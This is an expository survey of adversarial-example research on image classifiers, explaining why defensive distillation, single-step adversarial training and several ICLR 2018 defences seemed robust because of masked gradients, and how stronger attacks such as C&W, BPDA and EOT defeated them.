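The soft label for a badly written 7 might be 60% for 7 and 40% for 1. Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to reduce overfitting and make the network less sensitive to small changes in the image.

The test used JSMA on 100 images from each dataset, with one attempt to get each image classified as each of the nine wrong classes. An attempt could change at most 112 values in the image. The table gives the share of the 900 attempts per dataset that succeeded.

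| Temperature in training | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

Distillation at T = 1 made little difference, so the defence needed a high temperature. At T = 100, only four of the 900 attempts on MNIST succeeded. Distillation at T = 20 changed accuracy only slightly, from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

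Papernot and colleagues also estimated robustness as the average share of pixels that JSMA had to change to reach its easiest target. On MNIST, this share rose from 1.55% to 14.08% with distillation. But JSMA was limited to changing 112 pixels, or 14.29% of an MNIST image, so most of these searches probably reached the limit and failed, in which case the estimate mainly reflects that limit.

### How the gradient reaches zero

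For an image whose true class is y, the cross-entropy loss at T = 1 is

L = −log p_y = −Z_y + log(e^Z₁ + e^Z₂ + … + e^Z_N)

The derivative of the last term with respect to a logit Z_i is e^Z_i divided by the sum, which is p_i. The first term contributes −1 for the true class and nothing for the others. The full derivative is therefore p_y − 1 for the true class and p_i for each wrong class, which in both cases is the predicted probability minus the true label. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, point out that this holds for any architecture that ends in a softmax and trains with cross-entropy.

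To get the gradient for the pixels, multiply each of these derivatives by the gradient of its logit, ∇Z_i, and add the results:

∇L = (p_y − 1) · ∇Z_y + the sum of p_i · ∇Z_i over every wrong class i

Because 1 − p_y is the total probability of the wrong classes, the gradient equals the sum of p_i · (∇Z_i − ∇Z_y) over the wrong classes i. Each term is multiplied by p_i, so the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more certain of the right answer.

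Distillation makes the network's predictions extremely confident. During training, the softmax divides the logits by T, and the logits grow about T times larger to compensate. Setting T back to 1 removes the division but leaves the logits large. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute values of an MNIST image's ten logits averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

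Suppose, for illustration, that the true class's logit equals that whole sum and the other nine logits are zero. A true logit of 5.8 gives each wrong class a probability of about 0.3%, while a true logit of 482 gives each about 10⁻²⁰⁹. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the latter probability as zero, and the gradient also becomes zero.

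FGSM would still work if the gradient were merely tiny, because it uses only the sign of each entry. An entry of 10⁻³⁰ moves its pixel by the full ε, just as an entry of 10 would. But the sign of zero is zero, so when every entry is zero, no pixel moves and the attack returns the original image.

Rounding can also distort the gradient before reducing it to zero. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the wrong classes' combined probability falls below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The true class's term in the gradient then disappears, while the wrong classes' terms may survive. With a single rival class, this begins when the true class's logit leads by about 17, and the rival's probability reaches zero at a lead of about 104. Between those leads, FGSM moves the image towards the rival class but ignores how the change affects the true class.

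Papernot and colleagues saw the gradients vanish and interpreted this as smoothness. The number of CIFAR-10 test images with a mean gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 of 10,000 without distillation to 7,908 with distillation at temperature T = 100. Their analysis showed that raising T reduces the softmax's derivatives if the logits stay fixed. They expected the lower sensitivity to persist after T returned to 1, though they said this needed further analysis. However, the logits grow during training, which roughly cancels the division by T.

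This effect does not require soft labels. Katzir and Elovici trained a single network on ordinary labels at a high temperature, then lowered the temperature to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate and as resistant to attack as a distilled network.

### FGSM and its targeted version

Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that FGSM at ε = 0.3 succeeded on 88.03% of MNIST test images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100. Many of the remaining successes could be ordinary classification errors. In the original experiments, distillation lowered MNIST accuracy from 99.51% by up to 1.28 points, so a distilled network might mislabel as many as 1.8% of images without an attack.

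Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, examined the images that the attacks produced. On MNIST and notMNIST, a similar dataset of letters, FGSM usually left images unchanged when attacking the distilled network, but SVHN was an exception. With targeted FGSM, which used the next digit or letter as the target, the gradients no longer vanished and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable as the others.

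The same derivation explains this. A targeted attack computes the loss as if the target t were the true label, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1. On a confident network p_t is almost zero, so this derivative is almost −1, and the derivative for the true class y is almost 1. The targeted gradient is therefore close to ∇Z_y − ∇Z_t, and subtracting it from the input raises the target's logit and lowers the true class's logit.

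With two classes, the targeted and untargeted FGSM steps should be identical. The untargeted step follows p_t · (∇Z_t − ∇Z_y) and the targeted step follows p_y · (∇Z_t − ∇Z_y). These point in the same direction, and FGSM ignores their lengths. But Katzir and Elovici distilled a two-class MNIST network at T = 30 and found that targeted FGSM fooled it while untargeted FGSM mostly failed. Only rounding can make the two attacks differ, so the network resisted untargeted FGSM because of the number format.

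Carlini and Wagner also defined FGSM with a target label, but reported that its gradients were almost always zero. The way the software computes the loss may explain the disagreement. If it calculates p_t separately and rounds it to zero before taking the logarithm, no usable gradient remains. If it combines the softmax and the logarithm in one operation, it computes the −1 correctly.

Katzir and Elovici conclude more broadly that blocking targeted attacks would require destroying the gradients a network needs to learn. However, the attacks they consider come after training, when the network no longer needs those gradients. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, exploited this by putting the logits through a sigmoid or tanh function, which flattens out at both ends. They trained at a high temperature and removed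 it afterwards, which pushed the function's inputs into its flat regions and made the targeted gradient vanish too. An attacker who has the weights could leave the function out when computing the attack. The function preserves the order of the logits, so an image that changes the label without it should still do so when it is restored.

### Two ways for JSMA to fail

JSMA is a targeted attack, so the surviving targeted gradient might be expected to save it. The version that Papernot and colleagues ran on distilled networks uses the derivatives of the probabilities themselves, though, and cross-entropy uses the derivative of their logarithm. Those two are related by

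∇ log p_t = ∇p_t ÷ p_t

On a distilled network, the target-class probability p_t and its gradient ∇p_t are both tiny. Their ratio, ∇p_t/p_t, has an ordinary magnitude, but JSMA uses only ∇p_t, which rounds to zero. Every pair of pixels therefore has a saliency score of zero, and the attack has no basis for choosing one.

The logit version of JSMA keeps its gradients but fails because it gives full weight even to classes with no chance of becoming the label. Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation worsens this by enlarging the logits, so those of irrelevant classes vary more and lead the attack to reject useful changes.

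Larger logits alone cannot explain why the saliency attack fails. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both α and β by 100, without changing their signs or the ranking of pixel pairs. Distillation must also change how the logits move relative to one another. The soft labels may be responsible, since they also require the network to match the teacher's probabilities for unlikely classes, but Carlini and Wagner did not test this.

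Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made JSMA work again with small changes. They went back to probabilities but divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradients. They also replaced the product of α and β with a difference and chose one pixel at a time. With probabilities, this difference ranks pixels by how much they raise the target class's probability.

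Against a network distilled at T = 100 on MNIST, the repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that they tuned their changes to the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison does not show that distillation makes a network weaker. But the original 0.45% success rate greatly understated how often changing 112 pixels could fool a distilled network.

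### FGSM after rescaling

Carlini and Wagner report that distillation still stopped FGSM when the logits were divided by T, and say they cannot explain why, since the division should repair this attack too. They cite Papernot and McDaniel's FGSM report for this result, but that report describes only the attack on undivided logits.

Dividing the logits by T returns the distilled network to its training-time form, with ordinary-sized logits. It then differs from an undefended network mainly in having learned from soft labels, which related evidence suggests can weaken a one-step attack. Label smoothing, a simpler method, replaces the usual target of 100% for the true class with something like 90% and spreads the rest over the other classes. Papernot and colleagues mention an independent test in which label smoothing partly resisted FGSM, but JSMA still succeeded in 86% of their own attempts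 against a smoothed MNIST network.

*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) similarly concluded that smoothing defeats most gradient attacks but gives no stable robustness. Larger steps, restarts and different starting points helped to break the defense. If soft labels from a teacher work the same way, FGSM's single step could fail on rescaled logits while a longer search succeeded. None of these studies ran FGSM on a distilled network with rescaled logits, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

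Rescaling the logits can restore an iterative attack on other networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 100 steps on a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. The attack was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's predicted labels.

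### The C&W attack at every temperature

The C&W attack compares logits directly, so its gradient contains no probability that could round to zero. It also searches for the weight c, which lets it adjust to logits a hundred times larger than usual. Against networks distilled at T = 100, it reached every target in all three norms. The table compares its mean perturbation for random targets on distilled and ordinary networks.

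| Dataset | Norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0 | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". This conclusion fits the MNIST results better than the CIFAR-10 ones, where the mean L2 and L∞ changes grew by about 80%. Even after that increase, the L∞ change was only about six brightness steps out of 255, within the common budget of 8/255. The comparison covers one network of each kind, so ordinary variation between training runs could also explain some of the increase.

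Carlini and Wagner then trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as in the original experiments, but the mean L2 change that the C&W attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). If JSMA had failed because the networks were more robust, the C&W attack should have needed larger changes at higher temperatures. They did not report the same test for CIFAR-10, where it would have helped to explain the 80% increase.

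### Examples made on undefended networks

An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients by using those of another model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), FGSM failed against networks distilled at T = 5, 10 and 100 when it used their own gradients, but succeeded at all three temperatures when it used those of an undistilled substitute. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that distilled networks generally did no better than undefended ones against adversarial examples generated on other models, and often did worse.

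Carlini and Wagner tested transfer with their own attack at different values of κ, the margin by which the target class's logit must exceed every other logit. Transfer success between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20. The success rate from an ordinary network to a distilled one reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation thus made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it at high κ.

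In 2017, *Extending Defensive Distillation* listed transfer and optimization attacks as ways around the defence. It attributed the success of optimization attacks to gradient masking and proposed a revised version of the defence meant to resist both kinds of attack.

### Changing the temperature without retraining

An ordinary network and a distilled one are trained separately, so they may differ in more than their gradients. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, avoided this problem by changing the temperature of a single trained model. They divided the logits of DeBERTa, a language model they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative, by a number much smaller than 1. This made the model's probabilities extreme without changing any of its labels.

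The original model had 88.96% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 20.42% under an attack that replaces words. A version with extreme predicted probabilities had 59.29% accuracy under the same attack. The attack's success rate on initially correct reviews fell from about 77% to 33%, even though the same altered reviews would fool both versions. The attack looks for word changes that lower the model's confidence, and when confidence stayed near 100%, there was little change to guide the search. Restoring a normal temperature before the attack removed most of the apparent gain.

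Raina and colleagues also report that training at a higher temperature can bring some real robustness, which remains when the attacker can choose the attack temperature. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) likewise reports strong robustness in models trained at high temperatures and examines the effect through PGD's gradient. High temperatures can weaken that gradient without removing any adversarial examples, so these results need a second test with rescaled logits or a loss that bypasses the softmax.

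## Networks trained on single-step attacks

Adversarial training on FGSM or another one-step attack can lower the attack's success rate while leaving gradients at ordinary size, unlike defensive distillation, which stopped attacks by shrinking the gradient to zero. The network learns to curve its loss surface near each image so that the single step doesn't cause a misclassification. One network trained this way had an error rate of 26.6% under a one-step attack and 64.8% when the same attack began with a random step. Single-step training can also make a network robust, but testing with FGSM isn't enough to distinguish the two outcomes.

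### Two ways to lower the training loss

Adversarial training aims to lower the loss on the worst image within the perturbation budget. Searching for that image takes many gradient steps, so single-step training uses the image one step away instead. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that the network can then reduce its training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no image within the budget has a high loss, or it can reshape its loss surface so that the single step doesn't reach the high-loss images. The second is possible because the direction of the step depends on the weights being trained. Both reduce the training loss, so that loss can't be used to tell them apart.

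A classifier for single-pixel images shows the difference between a robust network and a masked one. The attack changes the pixel's brightness by t steps, where t can range from −8 to 8. The label is correct as long as the margin, the true class's logit minus its rival's, is positive. On the robust network, the margin is 10 + t. On the masked network, it is 4 − t when t is between −1 and 1, t + 2 when t is above 1, and t + 6 when t is below −1.

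| Change in brightness (t) | Lead on the robust network | Lead on the masked network |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 2 | −2 (wrong label) |
| −4 | 6 | 2 |
| −1 | 9 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| +1 | 11 | 3 |
| +4 | 14 | 6 |
| +8 | 18 | 10 |

FGSM fails on both networks. On the robust network, it darkens the pixel by 8 and finds the worst image available, but the network still labels that image correctly. On the masked network, the gradient at the original image points towards brightening, so FGSM brightens the pixel. The loss rises for one step of brightness and then falls, so FGSM ends at a lead of 10 and a lower loss than at the start. Darkening the pixel by 8 would have changed the label.

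### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained one Inception v3 network on FGSM examples and another on examples made by a single step towards the least likely class. They then attacked each network with the method it had been trained on. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, with budgets on the 0–255 scale.

| Method in training and attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
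| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones. At ε = 8, it classified about 6,000 more of the 50,000 photographs correctly after the attack than before. The usual formula for the attack's success rate on initially correct images therefore gives −16%.

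FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that label. Kurakin and colleagues believe that the network learned to recognize the pattern and recover the label from it, an effect they call label leaking. When the attack stepped towards the least likely class, which does not require the true label, accuracy on adversarial images stayed below accuracy on clean images. The maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples in 2014 also leaked labels, but on only 79 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few to outweigh its errors.

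Kurakin and colleagues report that the effect also disappears under iterative attacks, presumably because several steps produce more varied and less predictable patterns, but they give no figures for this. Their published iterative results are for a network trained on single least-likely steps, which did not make it robust to iterative attacks. At ε = 16, its accuracy was 73.9% under the single-step attack used in training and 1.5% under the iterative version, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network under the iterative version. Under the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 23.2%, slightly below the undefended network's 25.9%.

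### A random step that beat the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues examined that Inception v3 network and trained an Inception ResNet v2 network in the same way. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs with single steps towards the least likely class, at a budget of 16/256.

They also introduced an attack that first uses half the budget to brighten or darken each pixel at random. It then computes the gradient at the new image and uses the other half for an ordinary gradient step. If the two steps change a pixel in opposite directions, the pixel returns to its original value. Because this leaves many values unchanged, the attack might seem weaker than a full gradient step. For comparison, a two-step iterative attack used the gradient for both halves. The table gives top-1 error rates over all photographs.

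| Network | No attack | One step | Best transfer attack | Random move, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

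These error rates mean that, on the adversarially trained Inception v3, the single step succeeded on about 6% of the photographs the network initially classified correctly, the best transfer attack on 18% and the attack with a random move on 55%. Transfer attacks succeeded less often than the white-box step on both undefended networks and more often on both adversarially trained ones.

The comparison with two gradient steps is more informative because both attacks recompute the gradient halfway and finish with the same kind of step, so they differ only in the first half of the budget. Compared with moving at random in that half, following the gradient gave an error rate 6 to 14 points higher on the undefended networks but 6.5 points lower on the adversarially trained Inception v3. The gradient at the original photograph was therefore less useful than a random direction on that network, but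 the network was not robust, since most photographs still had an adversarial example within the budget.

The same thing happens in the one-pixel example. The first gradient step of 4 brightens the pixel to +4, where the gradient reverses direction, and the second step returns it to the original image. A random start darkens the pixel half the time, and following the gradient from −4 leads to −8, where the network predicts the wrong label.

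A higher error rate after the random move would not be enough to show masking, because the move also raised the error rate on undefended networks. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, an attack with two gradient steps still caused more errors than one that began with the random move. The evidence of masking in that network comes mainly from the transfer attacks and from the random move's larger effect, which raised the error rate by 16 points, compared with 6 on the undefended version.

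Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distortion more directly. On the undefended Inception v3, the single step reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, but on the adversarially trained version it reached only 7%. The attack had failed on distilled networks for lack of a gradient, but here the average gradient was longer after adversarial training (0.17 against 0.10). Examples made on the adversarially trained network were also less effective against Inception v4, where they caused a 31.1% error rate, compared with 39.2% for those made on the undefended network. If training had only made the network resist harmful changes, its examples should have remained harmful to other networks.

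A small change in architecture can determine whether this happens. One of their MNIST networks had an input dropout layer, which blanks out random pixels during training. After adversarial training at ε = 0.3, its error rate was 11.6% under FGSM and 11.1% under the version with a random move. Without the dropout layer, the error rate fell to 4.3% under FGSM but rose to 40.6% under the version with a random move.

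As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues added adversarial examples from other, fixed networks to the training data, because training cannot weaken these examples by changing the network's own gradients. For Inception ResNet v2, this lowered the highest error rate among 20 transfer attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. The networks were still vulnerable to white-box iterative attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

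Training on single-step examples can also start well and then fail abruptly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. The network's accuracy under PGD drops to zero, on both training images and new ones, while FGSM appears to become less effective.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. At first, FGSM and PGD were almost equally strong attacks, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above that under FGSM. Around the 23rd epoch, the error rate under PGD jumped from 59.9% to 100%. The error rate under FGSM fell at the same time from 56.5% to 13.3%, so testing with FGSM alone would have shown a large improvement.

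Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a similar network's weights every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. In a comparable run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Even an iterative attack can miss the collapse; under PGD with three steps of 2/255, robust accuracy appeared to rise to 86%.

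Small changes to the training step can determine whether the collapse occurs. Wong and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 8/255, then attacked them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
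| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues chose the random starting point uniformly from the whole permitted range. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier trained a network on MNIST with a different random move, but its accuracy under PGD was only 18.0%. When Wong and colleagues repeated that training method ten times, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% and varied greatly between runs. With a uniform start and a full step, it averaged 86.2% and varied little.

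Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 worked up to a budget of 6/255. Adding a random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Training with two PGD steps also collapsed in some runs at 16/255.

Even a network with one convolutional layer and four filters collapsed at 10/255. One of the filters had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the effect with gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In the ResNet-18, alignment had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, but no single filter seemed responsible.

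The order reversed on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 trained with plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but one trained with a random start collapsed at 6/255. These were single runs because repeating them would have taken too much computation.

### Competing explanations of the collapse

Wong and colleagues attributed the failure to a lack of variety in the FGSM training examples. Plain FGSM moves almost every pixel by exactly ε, so a network could learn to classify images correctly only at that distance. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the adversarial examples it found tended to lie between the original image and the edge of the budget.

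In *SORA* (2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues varied the budget of the FGSM attack on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255, so the full step had passed over the region where the network gives wrong labels. Kurakin and colleagues had found in 2016 that networks trained with one value of ε became robust only to that value, so they chose ε at random for each training image.

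Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested and rejected the explanation that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied. They trained with PGD but pushed every pixel to the edge of its range, as FGSM does, and robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They also matched the result of random-start training without randomness by shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255. With early stopping, the two methods reached 45.35% and 45.60%. They argue that a random start helps because it reduces the average L2 length of the perturbation, and the gradient is more accurate over shorter distances.

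The SORA results fit this account better than they fit the case for variety. SORA compares the gradients before and after the training step, which training already computes, and shortens later steps when they disagree. It also gives each pixel a random share of the step. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, removing the random shares lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive step size lowered it to 17.23%.

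Other recent work looks for warning signs of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, shortly beforehand, a few training examples already have a lower loss after the attack than before it, as in the one-pixel example. It proposes penalizing these examples as a remedy. Teymourian and colleagues found that the agreement between their two gradients began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

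*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern instead of the image's real features. This explanation resembles the one for label leaking and would help explain why accuracy under FGSM sometimes exceeds clean accuracy after a collapse.

Pan investigated why training does not reverse the loss of robustness. He kept a running average of the network's weights, which stayed robust through the collapse, and measured training loss and robust accuracy along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by about 70%. Training therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back toward the robust average.

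That small change in loss is hard to reconcile with the jump in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, which should have reduced the training loss considerably. Pan's label smoothing may account for part of the difference. At his setting of 0.4, even a perfect fit has a cross-entropy loss of about 1.4 on ten classes, compared with 2.3 for uniform guessing, so large gains in accuracy could produce only small relative changes in the loss.

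### Single-step training that keeps the loss nearly linear

FGSM finds the worst image within the perturbation budget if the gradient is constant across that range, so single-step training should work as long as the loss stays nearly linear around each image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion enforced this with GradAlign, which adds one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss as a penalty. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD from ten starting points.

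| Training method | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD with ten steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which does not use gradients, lowered the accuracy of the GradAlign network to 44.54% and that of the random-start network to 42.80% at 8/255. These accuracies are two to three points lower than under PGD. Drops of this size are typical of networks that had seemed robust under PGD, and they give no sign that PGD had missed a collapse in robustness. At 16/255, AutoAttack lowered the GradAlign network's accuracy to 20.56%.

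GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower, which uses up much of the time saved by taking one step. Its gap to ten-step PGD training was also larger on SVHN, where its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 42.08%, ten points lower than PGD training's.

Some evidence of robustness in small networks does not depend on any attack. Wong and colleagues used an exact verification method on MNIST networks and proved that the one trained with random-start FGSM classified 96.8% of images correctly under every possible change within a budget of 0.1, compared with 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. Both networks were trained at a budget of 0.3, but verifying them at that budget would have taken too long.

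Newer single-step methods come close to multi-step training even under AutoAttack. Pan penalized differences between the network's logits on a clean image and on its single-step adversarial example, and reset the weights to their running average if accuracy under PGD fell more than eight points below its best value. The table compares the robust accuracy of 18-layer residual networks under AutoAttack at 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

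| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark selects the best version of each network from the whole of training, and that version may come from before a collapse. Pan's method took about half as long as multi-step training. The resets mattered only on CIFAR-10, in one of four runs, and never occurred in the reported runs on the other two datasets. They also could not fix plain FGSM training, whose average weights drift too.

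Methods that work on these datasets can still fail on others. Teymourian and colleagues tested a PreAct ResNet-18 on PathMNIST with AutoAttack at 8/255. Accuracy was 1.89% after training with the penalty on examples with falling loss, 1.90% with a method that adds more random noise, and 35.54% with SORA. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same three methods were much closer, at 17.18%, 15.52% and 18.56%.

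Even a long PGD attack can overestimate a network's robustness. Without resets, two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. These two networks had about 25% accuracy under 50-step PGD, but only about 7.5% under AutoAttack.

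## Published defences tested again with stronger attacks

Networks trained on single-step attacks can learn to produce misleading gradients, but some defences do this by design, for example by adding a step that has no usable gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which were claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks with corrected gradients defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

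### Three ways to lose the gradient

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the output of some step in the defence jumps instead of changing smoothly. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros that shows which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A tiny change to either value doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero. But an attack with a budget of 0.031 can raise 0.69 to 0.721, which crosses the next threshold and changes the network's input.

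The correction is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the image through the real defence to get the output, but uses a smooth stand-in for the troublesome step when it calculates the gradient. If a preprocessing step g barely alters the image, as JPEG compression does, the stand-in can simply leave the image alone:

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, calculated at the point g(x)

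For thermometer encoding, the stand-in replaces each digit with a value that stays at zero below its threshold and rises smoothly above it. The stand-in makes each gradient slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues also tried computing the output with the stand-in, which made the attack much weaker or useless on the defences they mention.

Some defences randomise gradients by altering the image or the network differently each time. A step that helps against one random draw may do nothing against the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws, which gives the gradient of the average loss, and steps in that direction.

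Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs many computational steps in sequence before classifying the image. The chain rule multiplies one factor per step, so 50 factors of 0.5 give a product of about 10⁻¹⁵, and 50 factors of 2 give about 10¹⁵. The attack can avoid these steps by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defence would leave unchanged, and searching over z instead of the pixels.

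### Three defences before and after

The new attacks on these three defences had an L∞ budget of 0.031, about eight brightness steps.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The original paper on thermometer encoding also tested it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. The corrected attack cut that to 30%, while a network adversarially trained on PGD examples without the encoding kept 47%. The original results had already suggested that the white-box attack was weak, because adversarial examples made on another network reduced accuracy to 67%, 13 points lower.

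Random resizing scales each ImageNet photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and pads it with zeros to 331. If the padding can go anywhere, there are 12,528 possible arrangements. EOT needs only a sample of these at each step, whereas the designers attacked a small fixed set and ruled out a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues counted an EOT attack as successful only if the image fooled the network ten times out of ten, and their attack still produced the chosen wrong label on every image.

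PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. Its designers thought that vanishing gradients and the amount of computation ruled out an attack on the whole system. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to bypass the long computation, so the type of masking does not determine which correction an attacker must use. They replaced the published generative model with a related one, which may have affected the 9% result.

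The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which rebuilds MNIST digits with a generative network. Searching over the generator's inputs produced adversarial digits that a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged, but the real version rebuilds digits imperfectly, and this disrupted the adversarial ones. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

The two defences without masked gradients were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its paper claimed.

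### Checks for a weak attack, and how they mislead

Athalye and colleagues listed symptoms of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues turned similar tests into a checklist in 2019. Most of the tests assume that if one attacker can do everything another can, the first should never do worse.

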